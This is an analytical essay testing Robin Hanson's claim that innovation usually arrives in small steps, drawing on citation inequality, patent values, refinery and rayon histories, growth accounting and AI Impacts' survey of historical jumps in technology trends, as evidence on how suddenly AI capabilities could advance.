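Hanson took the finding from a 2018 review in *Science* by Santo Fortunato and others, which restated a 2008 result by Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano. *Universality of citation distributions*, the 2008 paper, compared articles, most of them from 1999, in 14 fields. Raw citation counts differed greatly between fields because authors in some fields cite far more than authors in others. An article with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering.

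To remove this difference, Radicchi and colleagues divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year. An aerospace article with 20 citations then scores about 3.5, while a developmental biology article with 100 scores about 2.6. The rescaled distributions for all 14 fields lay close to a single lognormal curve with σ² = 1.3 (σ ≈ 1.14). On that curve, the top tenth of articles receive about 44% of all citations and the top hundredth about 12%, calculated as Φ(σ − z). When they fitted each field separately, σ² ranged from 1.0 to 1.8, which implies a share of between 39% and 52% for the top tenth.

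No single article dominated any of these fields. The largest share of citations went to a 1990 neuroimaging article, which received 518, or 4.6% of the total for its field and year. Cybernetics, with just 704 articles, was the only computing field, and its σ² was also 1.3. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) describes it as the closest category to computer science in the comparison. The common curve is therefore based on very little data from computing, the field in dispute.

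Radicchi and colleagues also left out articles that nobody had cited. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) included them and tested the claim on about 750,000 articles from 184 fields. If every field followed the same curve, about 10% of each field's articles would belong to the top tenth overall. The proportion was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. It ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the study of paper and wood. Fields with an unusual proportion in 1994 tended to have one in 1999 too, so much of the variation was lasting.

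When Waltman and colleagues removed the uncited articles, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the limits, compared with 14 expected by chance. Hanson's phrase "remarkably constant" therefore fairly describes articles with at least one citation, but is too strong for all articles.

Radicchi and Castellano later accepted, in *A reverse engineering approach to the suppression of citation biases* (2012), that fields differ in spread as well as in average. They studied 2.9 million papers from six years between 1980 and 2004. In almost every field, they could reproduce the citation counts by raising the pooled counts for all fields to a fixed power and multiplying by a constant. If both distributions are lognormal, that power is the field's σ divided by the pooled σ. It was typically about 0.85, but it was 0.77 for agronomy and 1.19 for software engineering in 1999.

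Software engineering thus had a spread about 40% wider than the typical field, and the power stayed above 1 in all six years. If the typical field has σ = 1.14, the top tenth of software engineering papers would hold about 62% of the field's citations. Citations were therefore unusually unequal in at least one branch of computing long before today's AI methods, so a similar result for machine learning would have a precedent.

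The lognormal curve is an approximation. In 1980, the citations in 37% of fields were statistically consistent with it, but by 2004 only 4% were. Part of the decline may come from larger samples, which make small departures easier to detect. Redner's *How Popular is Your Paper?* examined 783,339 papers from 1981 and found that the most cited ones followed a Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 2, but it pooled papers from many subjects. *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years* (Thelwall and Wilson, 2015) studied 20 subjects separately and concluded that a Pareto distribution is unsuitable for papers from a single subject and year. A lognormal or a modified Pareto curve fitted better, though the parameter estimates seemed unreliable for both.

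### Hanson's test and the nearest available evidence

Hanson argues that larger advances gain more citations, so a field that progresses in larger lumps should have more unequal citations. If machine learning is much lumpier than other research, citations to its papers should depart from the distribution that most fields share. He thought there was enough data to detect this even if machine learning was the only unusual field and had been unusual only in the previous five years. He expected its citations to be about as unequal as those of most fields throughout history.

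Nobody appears to have published this test. A researcher would take the machine learning papers from one year, divide each paper's citations by the average, and compare the spread with that of other fields over the same period. Even 704 papers from a lognormal distribution are enough to estimate a σ of 1.14 to within about 0.03, so the age of the papers matters more than their number. Waltman and colleagues found that fields looked much less alike when they counted citations over three years instead of ten, whereas a five-year count gave results close to the ten-year one. Papers from the past two or three years are therefore too recent for a good test, but papers from 2017, including the one that introduced the transformer, are old enough.

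The nearest evidence covers computer science as a whole. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025. It measured citation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper receives them all. The coefficient stayed near 0.60 until 2017, rose to a peak of 0.69 and then fell slightly. The paper's citation data are limited before 2012, so the earlier part of the trend is less certain.

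For a lognormal distribution, the Gini coefficient equals 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1. Computer science's rise from 0.60 to 0.69 corresponds to an increase in σ from 1.19 to 1.44, and the top tenth's share of citations would grow from 46% to 56%. The same formula gives 0.58 for the common curve and 0.66 for anaesthesiology, the most unequal field in the 2008 comparison. By this conversion, computer science began close to the average field and became more unequal than any of the original 14.

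This is some evidence against Hanson's expectation, but the two measurements differ. Lu and colleagues counted the citations made in each year, while Radicchi and colleagues counted the citations that one year's papers had received over time. The series also covers only computer science, and citations may have become more unequal in other fields after 2017. Including uncited papers can also change the result substantially. Adding 29 of them to every 100 cited papers raises a Gini coefficient from 0.60 to 0.69, even if the cited papers' counts stay the same.

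Crowding could also explain the rise in inequality. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, and since 1990 about 54% of the researchers' moves between branches of computer science have been into AI. If newcomers mostly cite the same few famous papers, inequality will increase even when those papers contain no larger advances than earlier ones did. Lu and colleagues argue that breakthroughs attract the newcomers, and that bigger breakthroughs attract a larger share of researchers. If so, the rise partly reflects the size of the advances, but it is not enough to show how large they were.

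*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) also reports unusually unequal citations, in this case among papers that use AI in other sciences. The most cited fifth of these papers received about 80% of the citations, and the most cited half received 95%. In every discipline examined, citations were more unequal among papers that used AI than among other papers. A lognormal distribution with σ of about 1.68 reproduces both shares, whereas on the common curve the top fifth would receive only 62%. However, Hanson's test concerns papers that improve AI itself, which is different work from applying AI to a problem in biology or physics.

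Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared branches of AI with one another in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that computer vision had the greatest academic impact. They did not compare AI with other fields, so their results do not show whether AI as a whole is unusual.

The table compares these results with the money values of German patents. All its figures are based on an assumed lognormal distribution, so those for computer science and for papers that use AI are approximate conversions.

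| Group | σ | Top tenth hold | Top hundredth hold | Largest of 1,000 holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common citation curve | 1.14 | 44% | 12% | 3% |
| Computer science before 2017 | 1.19 | 46% | 13% | 3% |
| Computer science at its peak | 1.44 | 56% | 19% | 5% |
| Papers that use AI in other sciences | 1.68 | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| German patents, by money value | 2.46 | 88% | 55% | 26% |

Even the most unequal distribution of citations in the table is far more even than the distribution of patents' money values. Hanson could use this to argue that advances in AI are modest in size, but that argument works only if the number of citations rises roughly in proportion to the size of an advance.

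### What a citation count measures

Hanson raised one objection to his own test, that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its actual size. For example, two fields might each have 1,000 advances, with the largest twice as big as the tenth largest in one field and 50 times as big in the other. If rank alone determines citations, so that the best paper in each field gets 200 and the tenth best gets 60, the two citation curves will be identical although one field is much lumpier. Hanson thought such a match would be a surprising coincidence, and he wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields before accepting the objection.

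The money values provide a little of that evidence, since their tail indices varied widely between data sets. But those data sets cover different kinds of things, so they do not show that research fields differ as much.

Citations could also understate large differences, because a paper normally lists each earlier work once, whether it depends on that work completely or mentions it in passing. A paper whose whole method is built on the transformer adds one citation to the original transformer paper, and so does a paper that mentions the transformer only as background. A citation count therefore measures how many later authors referred to an advance, but not how much each of them gained from it.

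The common curve might have little to do with innovation. Radicchi and colleagues noted that votes for candidates in proportional elections follow a similar curve, with σ² of about 1.1. In both elections and scientific fields, many people choose among many options, and they often choose what others have already chosen. Early success then makes later success more likely, which sociologists call cumulative advantage.

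The *Science* review that Hanson quoted describes this process for papers. A paper's chance of a new citation grows with the number it already has, can decrease as it ages, and also depends on its appeal to scientists. Better papers tend to gain more citations in such a model, but early accidents can turn small differences in quality into large differences in citations.

*Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories* (Sanditov, 2005) applied the same idea to patents. In the simplest version of the model, a fixed group of patents receives citations one at a time, and each patent's chance of receiving the next one is proportional to the number it already has plus a constant. Sanditov reported that the model fitted citations to American and European patents surprisingly well.

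This process can create a lot of inequality among patents of equal quality. Suppose every patent starts with no citations and the constant is one half. A patent with one citation is three times as likely to receive the next one as a patent with none. After a very large number of citations, the top tenth of patents hold about 44% of them, the same share as on the common curve. The match is only partial, since the top hundredth hold about 8%, compared with 12% on the common curve. Even so, a field whose advances were all the same size could produce roughly the inequality that Radicchi and colleagues observed.

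Sanditov thought the extra citations reflected more than luck, because engineers who build on an invention often find new uses for it, which makes it more valuable and attracts further work. On this account, the final inequality in value is real, but the value accumulates through many later inventions. This supports Hanson's view that a big idea needs many small ones to realise its potential, and means a very high citation count need not indicate a sudden jump.

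Citation data also exclude secret work. Hanson's argument against a local takeoff assumes that the leading team would have to keep its main innovation from rivals. Other researchers cannot cite a method they don't know about, so such an advance would not appear in the data while its owner was using it to get ahead.

### Citations and the value of patents

After publishing his test, Hanson added that data on the value of patents and their citations might be more directly relevant. He asked whether the distributions of value and citations differ between topics. How useful patent citations are here depends on how closely they track value.

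In *A Penny for Your Quotes* (1990), Trajtenberg studied all 456 patents on computed tomography (CT) scanners from 1972 to 1986. Patent counts weighted by citations rose and fell closely with independent estimates of the benefits to society, whereas simple patent counts followed only spending on R&D. This is good evidence that citations contain information about value. But Trajtenberg compared totals over time, so the result does not imply that a patent with ten times as many citations is worth ten times as much.

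Evidence is mixed on whether citations track the value of individual patents. Harhoff, Narin, Scherer and Vopel compared citations with the values that owners had reported in the German survey and, according to Sanditov's summary, found that the two correlated well. Ziedonis (2002) used the licensing income of two American research universities and found that citations were good indicators of whether anyone would license a patent, but not of how much a licensed patent would earn.

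The economists David Abrams, Ufuk Akcigit and Jillian Grennan found a more serious problem when they compared the revenue from individual patents with their citations. Citations rose with value up to a point and then fell, so the most valuable patents had fewer citations than those of middling value. The economists suggested that some owners use patents to discourage rivals from working on similar technology, which would also reduce later citations.

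Many patent citations, unlike those in papers, come from lawyers and patent examiners, and Sanditov notes that inventors sometimes learn about an earlier patent only while applying for their own. Such a citation can still identify related technology, but it is not evidence that the later inventor learned from the earlier one.

These findings are compatible if citations mainly separate useful patents from useless ones. But the argument about AI depends on the size of the largest advances, and citations seem least informative about those.

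### Tail indices for citations and returns

Silverberg and Verspagen directly measured how quickly very large citation counts and monetary values become rarer as they increase. Their citation data came from two large collections, one from each of the European and US patent offices, and from Trajtenberg's dataset of CT scanner patents. Their monetary data were owners' valuations of patents in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and Harvard's licence income.

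For most of these data they used the Hill estimator, a standard way to find a tail index. It keeps only the values above a chosen threshold, divides each by the threshold and averages the natural logarithms of the results. The tail index is 1 divided by that average. If the threshold is 100 and the values above it are 200, 400 and 800, the logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the tail index is 0.72. If the values above it are 110, 130 and 170, the average is 0.30 and the tail index is about 3.4.

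As with the German patents, the result depends on the threshold, and a very high threshold leaves too few patents for a reliable estimate. Silverberg and Verspagen used the data to set the threshold. The Dutch and British values were available only in ranges, so for those they used maximum likelihood instead and tried several definitions of the tail.

The tail index was between 3 and 5 for citations but only about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns. In their 2004 working paper, Silverberg and Verspagen had estimated the index for returns at about 0.7. The citation indices were roughly constant over time and lower for American patents than for European ones.

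With a tail index of 4, one in 10,000 of the patents above a threshold is at least ten times the threshold, compared with one in five when the index is 0.7. The distributions as a whole resembled a lognormal, but Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that their tails are closer to a Pareto distribution. If that is also true of inventions far larger than any in the data, it favours the higher of the two earlier estimates of how common decisive inventions are.

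The two tail indices also indicate how strongly citations might compress differences in value. If value is proportional to citations raised to a fixed power, the tail index for value equals the index for citations divided by that power. Indices of 4 for citations and 0.7 for value imply a power of about 5.7, so a patent with twice as many citations would be worth about 50 times as much. The extremes of the published ranges give multiples from about 8 to 320. These figures are only illustrative, because the citations and the money values come from different groups of patents and the relationship between them is not exact.

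Hanson's test would still work if compression were the only distortion and were the same in every field, because a field with twice the spread in value would still have twice the spread in citations. The difficulty is that compression combines with other influences on citations, such as fashion and cumulative advantage.

Suppose the value of advances in an ordinary field has σ = 2.46, as the money value of German patents does. Dividing by 5.7 gives the spread in citations due to value, 0.43, or a variance of about 0.19. If the total variance is 1.3, as on the common curve, other influences account for the remaining 1.11. Now suppose a second field has twice the spread in value, with the same compression and the same other influences. Its variance due to value is four times as large, about 0.75, and its total variance is 1.86. The top tenth of its papers would hold 53% of the citations, compared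 with 44% in the ordinary field.

In the second field, the top 1% of advances would account for over 99% of the total value, compared with 55% in the ordinary field. Yet its citations would be only slightly more unequal than those of anaesthesiology, where the top 10% hold 52%. Finding an ordinary level of citation inequality in machine learning would therefore be weak evidence against unusual lumpiness. Finding an unusually high level would be somewhat more informative, but crowding could also cause it. In this example, a much lumpier field would show an increase about as large as the one Lu and colleagues found in computer science, but a modest number of extra uncited papers could also produce it.

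### Breakthroughs identified from the text of patents

The text of patents provides another measure, which does not depend on what anyone chooses to cite. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) compares the text of each patent with that of earlier and later patents. A patent scores highly if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. For example, a patent for a new way to make steel will score highly if its language is unlike that of earlier patents and later inventors describe similar methods.

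The data cover American technology from 1840 to 2010. Patents with high scores tended to receive more citations later, and the scores also correlated strongly with measures of market value. The patent text therefore contains some of the same information as citations, which makes it less likely that citation counts reflect only the habits of authors and examiners. The correlation with market value is also reassuring because monetary value and citations differ so much for the largest inventions.

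The main limitation for Hanson's question is that Kelly and colleagues defined breakthroughs as the patents with the highest scores. Some patents will always have the highest scores, even in a field that advances entirely through small steps, so finding breakthroughs in this sense does not show that progress is lumpy. The scores can help identify when and in which industries important inventions appeared, but a patent with twice the score of another did not necessarily improve performance by twice as much. Measuring that requires the engineering record of a particular technology, such as the fuel an engine burned or the output of a factory before and after each change.

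## Industry histories and the share of small improvements

Factory records come closer than citations to measuring what a change achieved, because an owner can compare the inputs a plant used before and after it. They also give the strongest support to Hanson's premise that most of the value in innovation usually lies in many small innovations. His 2018 post appealed to a "vast literature" for this claim. The best-known industry histories suggest that most gains arrived gradually, but they are less clear about which innovations produced them.

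### Rayon plants and oil refineries

Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, studied DuPont's factories for rayon, an artificial fibre. DuPont gave him detailed cost records and much of its investment data for a number of plants over thirty years, and let him question its staff. He attributed a very high proportion of the plants' efficiency gains to technical change. Economists mostly remember the book for its finding that minor technical changes together cut costs by more than major ones did. The plants were already making rayon when the records began, so the comparison excludes the invention of rayon itself.

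In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) followed cracking technology through several generations. Refiners get more gasoline out of crude oil by cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones. Standard Oil of Indiana began using the Burton process, the first commercially successful cracking process, in 1913. Workers had to shut down the equipment every day or so to clean it. In the early 1920s several companies introduced processes that ran continuously, including Tube and Tank. The French inventor Eugene Houdry then developed a process that used a catalyst to speed up the reaction, and it entered commercial use in 1936. Fluid catalytic cracking, in which the catalyst is a powder that flows like a liquid, followed in 1942.

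Enos divided the history of each process into an alpha phase, which runs from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase, in which refiners improve the process. They do this by building larger units, borrowing advances from other industries and learning to run the process better. The table gives the hours of labour each process needed to make enough gasoline for 100,000 ton-miles of transport.

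| Process | When new | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | not available |
| Fluid | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) |

Labour fell 140-fold in 42 years, yet Tube and Tank and the Houdry process both needed more labour when new than the improved process each replaced. If equal percentage cuts count as equal progress, improvements to existing processes account for 72% of the fall in labour and the arrival of new processes for 28%. By this measure, improvements also account for 80% of the fall in fuel and nearly all of the fall in raw material. Their share for capital is about half, but Enos measured capital in current dollars, so inflation distorts the figure. If progress is measured in hours saved instead, improvements account for 99% of the fall in labour, because most of the hours were saved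 while refiners were still improving the Burton process. Enos concluded that improving a process (the beta phase) was as significant as introducing it (the alpha phase).

These shares leave out the gain from introducing cracking, because the comparison begins with the first Burton plant rather than with refineries that made gasoline without cracking. This omission raises the share of small improvements. On the other hand, the calculation counts the whole fall from 4.7 to 0.8 hours as a gain from the fluid process, although part of it may have come from improvements to Houdry's process.

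A more serious difficulty is that a phase of improvement may not consist of many small innovations. Refiners improved Tube and Tank for 16 years, but Enos gives only the total effect, not the size of each step. Larger units can save labour without much new knowledge, and one clever change could account for much of the remaining improvement. Enos's figures are still good evidence that processes kept getting better after their introduction.

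The biggest break in the table came with the fluid process. Tube and Tank's labour requirement fell by about 6% a year between 1922 and 1938. At that rate, it would have fallen from 4.4 hours to 0.8 by about 1964, so the fluid process reached that level more than twenty years early. But the first fluid plant used over twice as much fuel as Houdry's for the same output. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, which covers the following fifty years, the fluid process was no more profitable in 1942 than the processes already in use. The large jump in one measure of performance therefore gave the process's owners no immediate commercial advantage.

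Rivals also had time to respond to new inventions. In Enos's sample, cracking inventions took an average of about 11 years to reach their first commercial use. For 35 other products and processes, including nylon, radar and the zipper, the average was 13.6 years. When Houdry's process proved valuable, Standard Oil of New Jersey and several other companies set out to get around his patents and had the fluid process ready in six years.

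### The economy without railroads

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railroads, which most people would consider a very large innovation. He compared the cost of moving freight by rail with the cost of moving it by river, canal and wagon, allowing for extra canals that Americans could have dug. He put the loss at less than 5% of national output. An economy growing by 4% a year makes up a loss of that size in about fifteen months.

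Critics objected mainly that Fogel held the rest of the economy fixed. Without cheap transport, many farms and factories would have been smaller or in different places, and companies would have had less reason to specialise or build large plants to serve the whole country. A comparison of freight costs leaves out most of those losses.

Fogel's figure is low partly because boats and wagons could do much of the same work, so it reflects the alternatives to railroads more than the size of the technical advance. It is also far above anything in the patent data. Five percent of a country's output is about 1,000 times the share of German output that the billion-mark patent earned in a year.

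### Inferring innovations from jobs

Industry histories cover a few industries that historians found interesting. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) instead used American business records from 1983 to 2013 to try to account for growth across the whole private nonfarm economy. In their analysis, a company can contribute to growth by improving its own product, replacing a rival's product with a better one (which economists call creative destruction), or creating a new kind of product.

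The records track only jobs, so the economists had to use a model to infer the innovations. In the model, a company with a better product attracts more customers and hires more workers. It grows modestly if it improves its own product, but a lot if it captures the market for a rival's product, causing the rival to shrink or close. The economists looked for the mix of innovations that best reproduced the actual pattern of job gains and losses.

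In the 2018 draft of the article, Garcia-Macia and colleagues attributed 59% of productivity growth between 1983 and 1993 to companies improving their own products. The share rose to 64% in the next decade and 73% in the one after. Creative destruction contributed between 23% and 28%, and new kinds of product contributed the rest. In the first decade, an improvement raised the quality of the product by 7.5% on average.

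These shares do not directly support Hanson, because they classify innovations by who made them and whose product they replaced, not by size. The model assumes that a company's improvements to its own product are as large, on average, as those that displace a rival. The finding that companies mostly improve their own products is therefore compatible with either large or small steps.

The 7.5% figure also depends heavily on the model's setup. Productivity grew by 1.66% a year in that decade, or about 8.6% over five years. The model allows each product at most one improvement in five years, and the best fit had every product improving once in each period, so the average improvement has to be close to the total growth. Ten successive improvements of about 0.7% would have produced nearly the same result, and the model would have counted them as one.

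The model provides equally little evidence about rare, very large improvements. It assumes that their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, and matching the growth of the first decade requires a tail index of about 15. With an index that high, only about one improvement in 40,000 doubles a product's quality. This frequency is derived from the assumed shape of the distribution and the overall rate of growth rather than observed.

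Information technology shows how much this assumption can matter. Productivity in the sector grew by 11.8% a year between 1983 and 1993 and by 26.4% a year in the following decade, while the estimated share from creative destruction rose from 17% to 36%. The model could reproduce such fast growth either by making every step larger or by making a few steps enormous. Garcia-Macia and colleagues assumed the first and raised the size of the smallest possible improvement, because the second required a tail so heavy that the variance of quality would be infinite.

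The division between types of innovation is uncertain too. Garcia-Macia and colleagues repeated the analysis using job changes inferred from manufacturing companies' productivity, since a company can become more productive without hiring. Creative destruction then accounted for 49% of growth and companies' improvements to their own products for 41%. When they used actual job changes but measured them over one year instead of five, the shares for 2003 to 2013 moved the other way, to 11% and 83%.

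In *Innovative Growth Accounting*, Klenow and Li (2020) dropped the assumption that the two types of improvement are equally large. They treated each plant, shop or office as a separate product, which let them observe when products appeared and disappeared. They still attributed about 60% of growth to companies' improvements to their own products. They attributed 27% to new kinds of product and only 13% to creative destruction, partly because many of the plants that closed were too small for their replacement to account for much growth. Companies with at least 5,000 workers employed a quarter of the workforce but produced only 11% of the growth, which fits Hanson's picture of progress spread across many organisations.

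Jo and Kim (2026) combined a model with records of American companies and concluded that creative destruction contributes more to growth than ordinary improvements do, and that a shift away from it slows the economy. This could be compatible with recent work that plays down creative destruction if one act of creative destruction adds more than one ordinary improvement but ordinary improvements are much more common.

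The job data make it fairly likely that most growth comes from companies improving their own existing products. This is a weaker conclusion than Hanson's, because these studies add up all the changes to a product without measuring each one. Also, in the model by Garcia-Macia and colleagues, any innovator can start from a product's current quality, whoever makes it, so the model can't be used to test whether a long run of improvements gives one company a lasting lead.

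### Dividing credit between innovations

Even with a record of every change, it would be hard to measure the size of each innovation, because innovations often depend on one another. Suppose a refinery can save $10 million a year by combining a new catalyst with a new way of moving it through the plant, but neither saves anything alone.

If engineers install the catalyst first and compare costs before and after each change, they would credit the catalyst with nothing and the moving system with $10 million. Installing the two in the opposite order reverses the credit. If they instead credit each part with what the refinery would lose without it, each gets $10 million, and the credits add up to twice the actual saving. Splitting the saving equally avoids both problems, but nothing in the plant's accounts requires an equal split, and someone who knew every fact about the refinery could defend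 any of these answers.

The method of dividing credit matters most when one large invention makes many small improvements possible. Imagine that an invention saves a refinery $1 million a year when new, and that each of nine later improvements saves another $1 million but is useless without it. Comparing costs before and after each change gives the original invention 10% of the total saving. If each improvement shares its saving equally with the invention, the invention gets 55%. If the invention is credited with everything the refinery would lose without it, it gets 100%.

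Hollander and Enos compared costs before and after changes, the method that gives early inventions the least credit. Fogel estimated what would have happened without the innovation. That method usually gives an innovation the most credit, but his estimate was small because alternatives were available. The findings that favour small improvements therefore depend partly on the choice of method.

The fluid process, for example, brought no extra profit in 1942, so the before-and-after method credits almost all of the gain to the next fifty years of work rather than to the original idea. Those later improvements all depended on the original concept, and *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* reports that none of them equalled its genius.

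The same dependence appears in the longer history of technology. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) explains the work of the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared that year's economics prize. Mokyr separates "macro inventions", radical breaks such as the windmill and the printing press, from the "micro inventions" that improve them. Before the Industrial Revolution, small improvements soon ran into diminishing returns because no new large idea renewed them. Large ideas also stalled because people knew too little about why they worked to keep improving them. In Mokyr's account, lasting growth began when the two kinds of invention started to reinforce each other.

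Hanson accepts that big insights need small ones to make them work. But if the small insights are also worthless without the big one, their large number is not evidence that the big one mattered little. Anyone deciding which research to fund would need to consider this, because a government that paid only for small improvements might eventually run out of things to improve.

The chance of a sudden AI advance depends on how much a team's technology improves on a particular date, so the before-and-after comparison is the right one to use. If the first fluid plant was no more profitable than its rivals, it gave its owners no sudden power over them, however valuable the idea later proved. Hanson can therefore accept that credit is partly arbitrary and still argue that gains usually arrive slowly. The British figures support him. The Academy notes that economic historians' reconstructions of Britain's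 growth during the Industrial Revolution show it was surprisingly slow by modern standards, with rapid advances confined to relatively few sectors.

### Deciding what counts as one innovation

The before-and-after comparison favours Hanson only when partial progress is already useful. The first atomic bomb is the clearest exception, and it is hard to say how many innovations it was. Hanson counts nuclear weapons as a big innovation, but the bomb's builders had to learn how to make plutonium and how to compress it evenly with explosives, among many other things. Each of these problems contained smaller ones.

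The same history can look extremely lumpy or perfectly even, depending on what counts as one innovation. Suppose the first bomb needed 50 separate advances and had a yield of 20 kilotons, and 50 later improvements each added 0.4 kilotons. If the bomb counts as one innovation, there are 51 innovations and the largest accounts for half of the total yield. If each advance counts separately and the first 50 share credit for the bomb's yield equally, there are 100 innovations and each accounts for 1%.

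Patents and papers have this problem too, since a company can protect one product with one patent or twenty. A study that finds many small innovations may partly be measuring how finely inventors or historians divide their work. Hanson's critics can make the opposite mistake by giving a project one name and treating everything in it as one discovery.

The jump in yield does not depend on how many innovations are counted. The team that had assembled the necessary advances gained the whole increase at once, so a long list of small innovations does not rule out a sudden jump.

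Hanson's claim holds up only as a claim about timing. In rayon and oil refining, much of the measured gain came after a working process existed, through changes to plants already making a saleable product. These histories do not establish that small innovations deserve most of the credit, or that they would have continued without large ones. They also apply best to technologies that are useful while still imperfect. A refinery can produce gasoline with half of the possible improvements, but a bomb will not explode with half of the necessary advances. The histories are a good guide to AI research to the extent that a new method improves performance before all its parts are in place.

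## The AI Impacts survey of sudden jumps in technology trends

If gains usually arrive slowly, performance records should rarely jump far ahead of their past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) surveys how often such jumps have happened. AI Impacts began collecting cases in 2015 and published its main results in April 2020. It used physical records, such as the longest bridge or the fastest Atlantic crossing at each date, so the results concern jumps in a trend, not the money or citations an invention earned.

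### How the researchers measured a jump

The researchers first looked for possible cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching for images of abrupt graphs and offering rewards, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Discover magazine reported that the rewards ranged from $50 to $500. The researchers collected about ninety possible cases, and when they described their method they had yet to examine or finish around fifty suggestions.

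For each case, AI Impacts had to choose what to measure. A cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, might increase the amount a worker can clean in a day, reduce the cost of cleaning it or injure fewer people. AI Impacts chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data. It avoided measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because these can jump for trivial reasons.

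Next, they estimated how fast the measure had been improving before each new record. They normally assumed either linear growth, which adds the same amount every year, or exponential growth, which adds the same percentage. They used the average rate between two earlier records rather than fitting a line, and judged for themselves when the current trend had begun. They counted two jumps in a row, but not a single jump, as the start of a new, faster trend.

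Finally, they converted each new record into years of progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years early. In general, the size of a jump under a linear trend is

(new record − old record) ÷ past gain per year − years since the old record.

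For an exponential trend, the formula uses the logarithms of the records. It also subtracts the years that have passed, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress in one step does not count as a jump.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic illustrates how the survey measures jumps. The fastest passenger ships improved from about 11.0 knots in 1841 to 26.1 knots in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. In 1919 two pilots flew across at an average of 106 knots. That gain of 80 knots would have taken about 361 years at the old rate. Almost ten years had passed since the last record, so the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend.

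The researchers recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. A small advance can qualify as large if the earlier trend was slow enough. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral in France became the tallest free-standing structure then in existence by about two metres. Structures had grown so slowly since prehistoric times that those two metres count as 138 years of progress. To deal with such cases, a researcher also labelled a jump robust if they judged it a clear break from an established trend, and did not give Beauvais that label.

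### The ten large, robust jumps

The survey covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity, and 15 had a large one. There were 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large and 20 were robust. They came from 63 events, because a single event can cause discontinuities in several trends. Ten of the events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

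| Year | Event | What jumped | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt | Height of the tallest structure | About 8,500 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working transatlantic cable | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
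| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery gun | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
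| 1987 | The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Five other events caused robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years: the warship *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), metal pellets that rocket engineers shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009).

Several famous inventions are missing from both lists. Katja Grace, one of the survey's four main authors, reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. After the printing press arrived, the number of books produced began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, but the researchers found no clear jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are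 poor. The performance of particle accelerators and telecommunications rose smoothly, and neither the chess nor the image-recognition trend had a jump of ten years.

An innovation's importance is therefore a poor guide to whether it caused a jump. The *Great Eastern* caused one even though it was a commercial failure.

### What caused the jumps

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump from a new physical phenomenon. Over about a thousand years, people had improved chemical explosives from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to almost twice its power. Grace (2015) noted in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by 1945 and 5 million times by 1960.

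AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. A nuclear chain reaction also requires a minimum mass of material, but this threshold does not explain why the energy released was thousands of times greater. The jump is estimated at 7,000 years, and it is still more than 3,000 years if the earlier trend is assumed to be linear, or exponential with early gunpowder left out.

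Timing and money may have contributed to the sudden progress in nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that most physicists came to believe such weapons were possible only from about 1939. The United States then spent roughly 1% of its 1943 GDP on them over a few years. This spending could explain the sudden progress, but the government may also have spent so much at once because physicists could already see that a bomb would be extraordinarily powerful.

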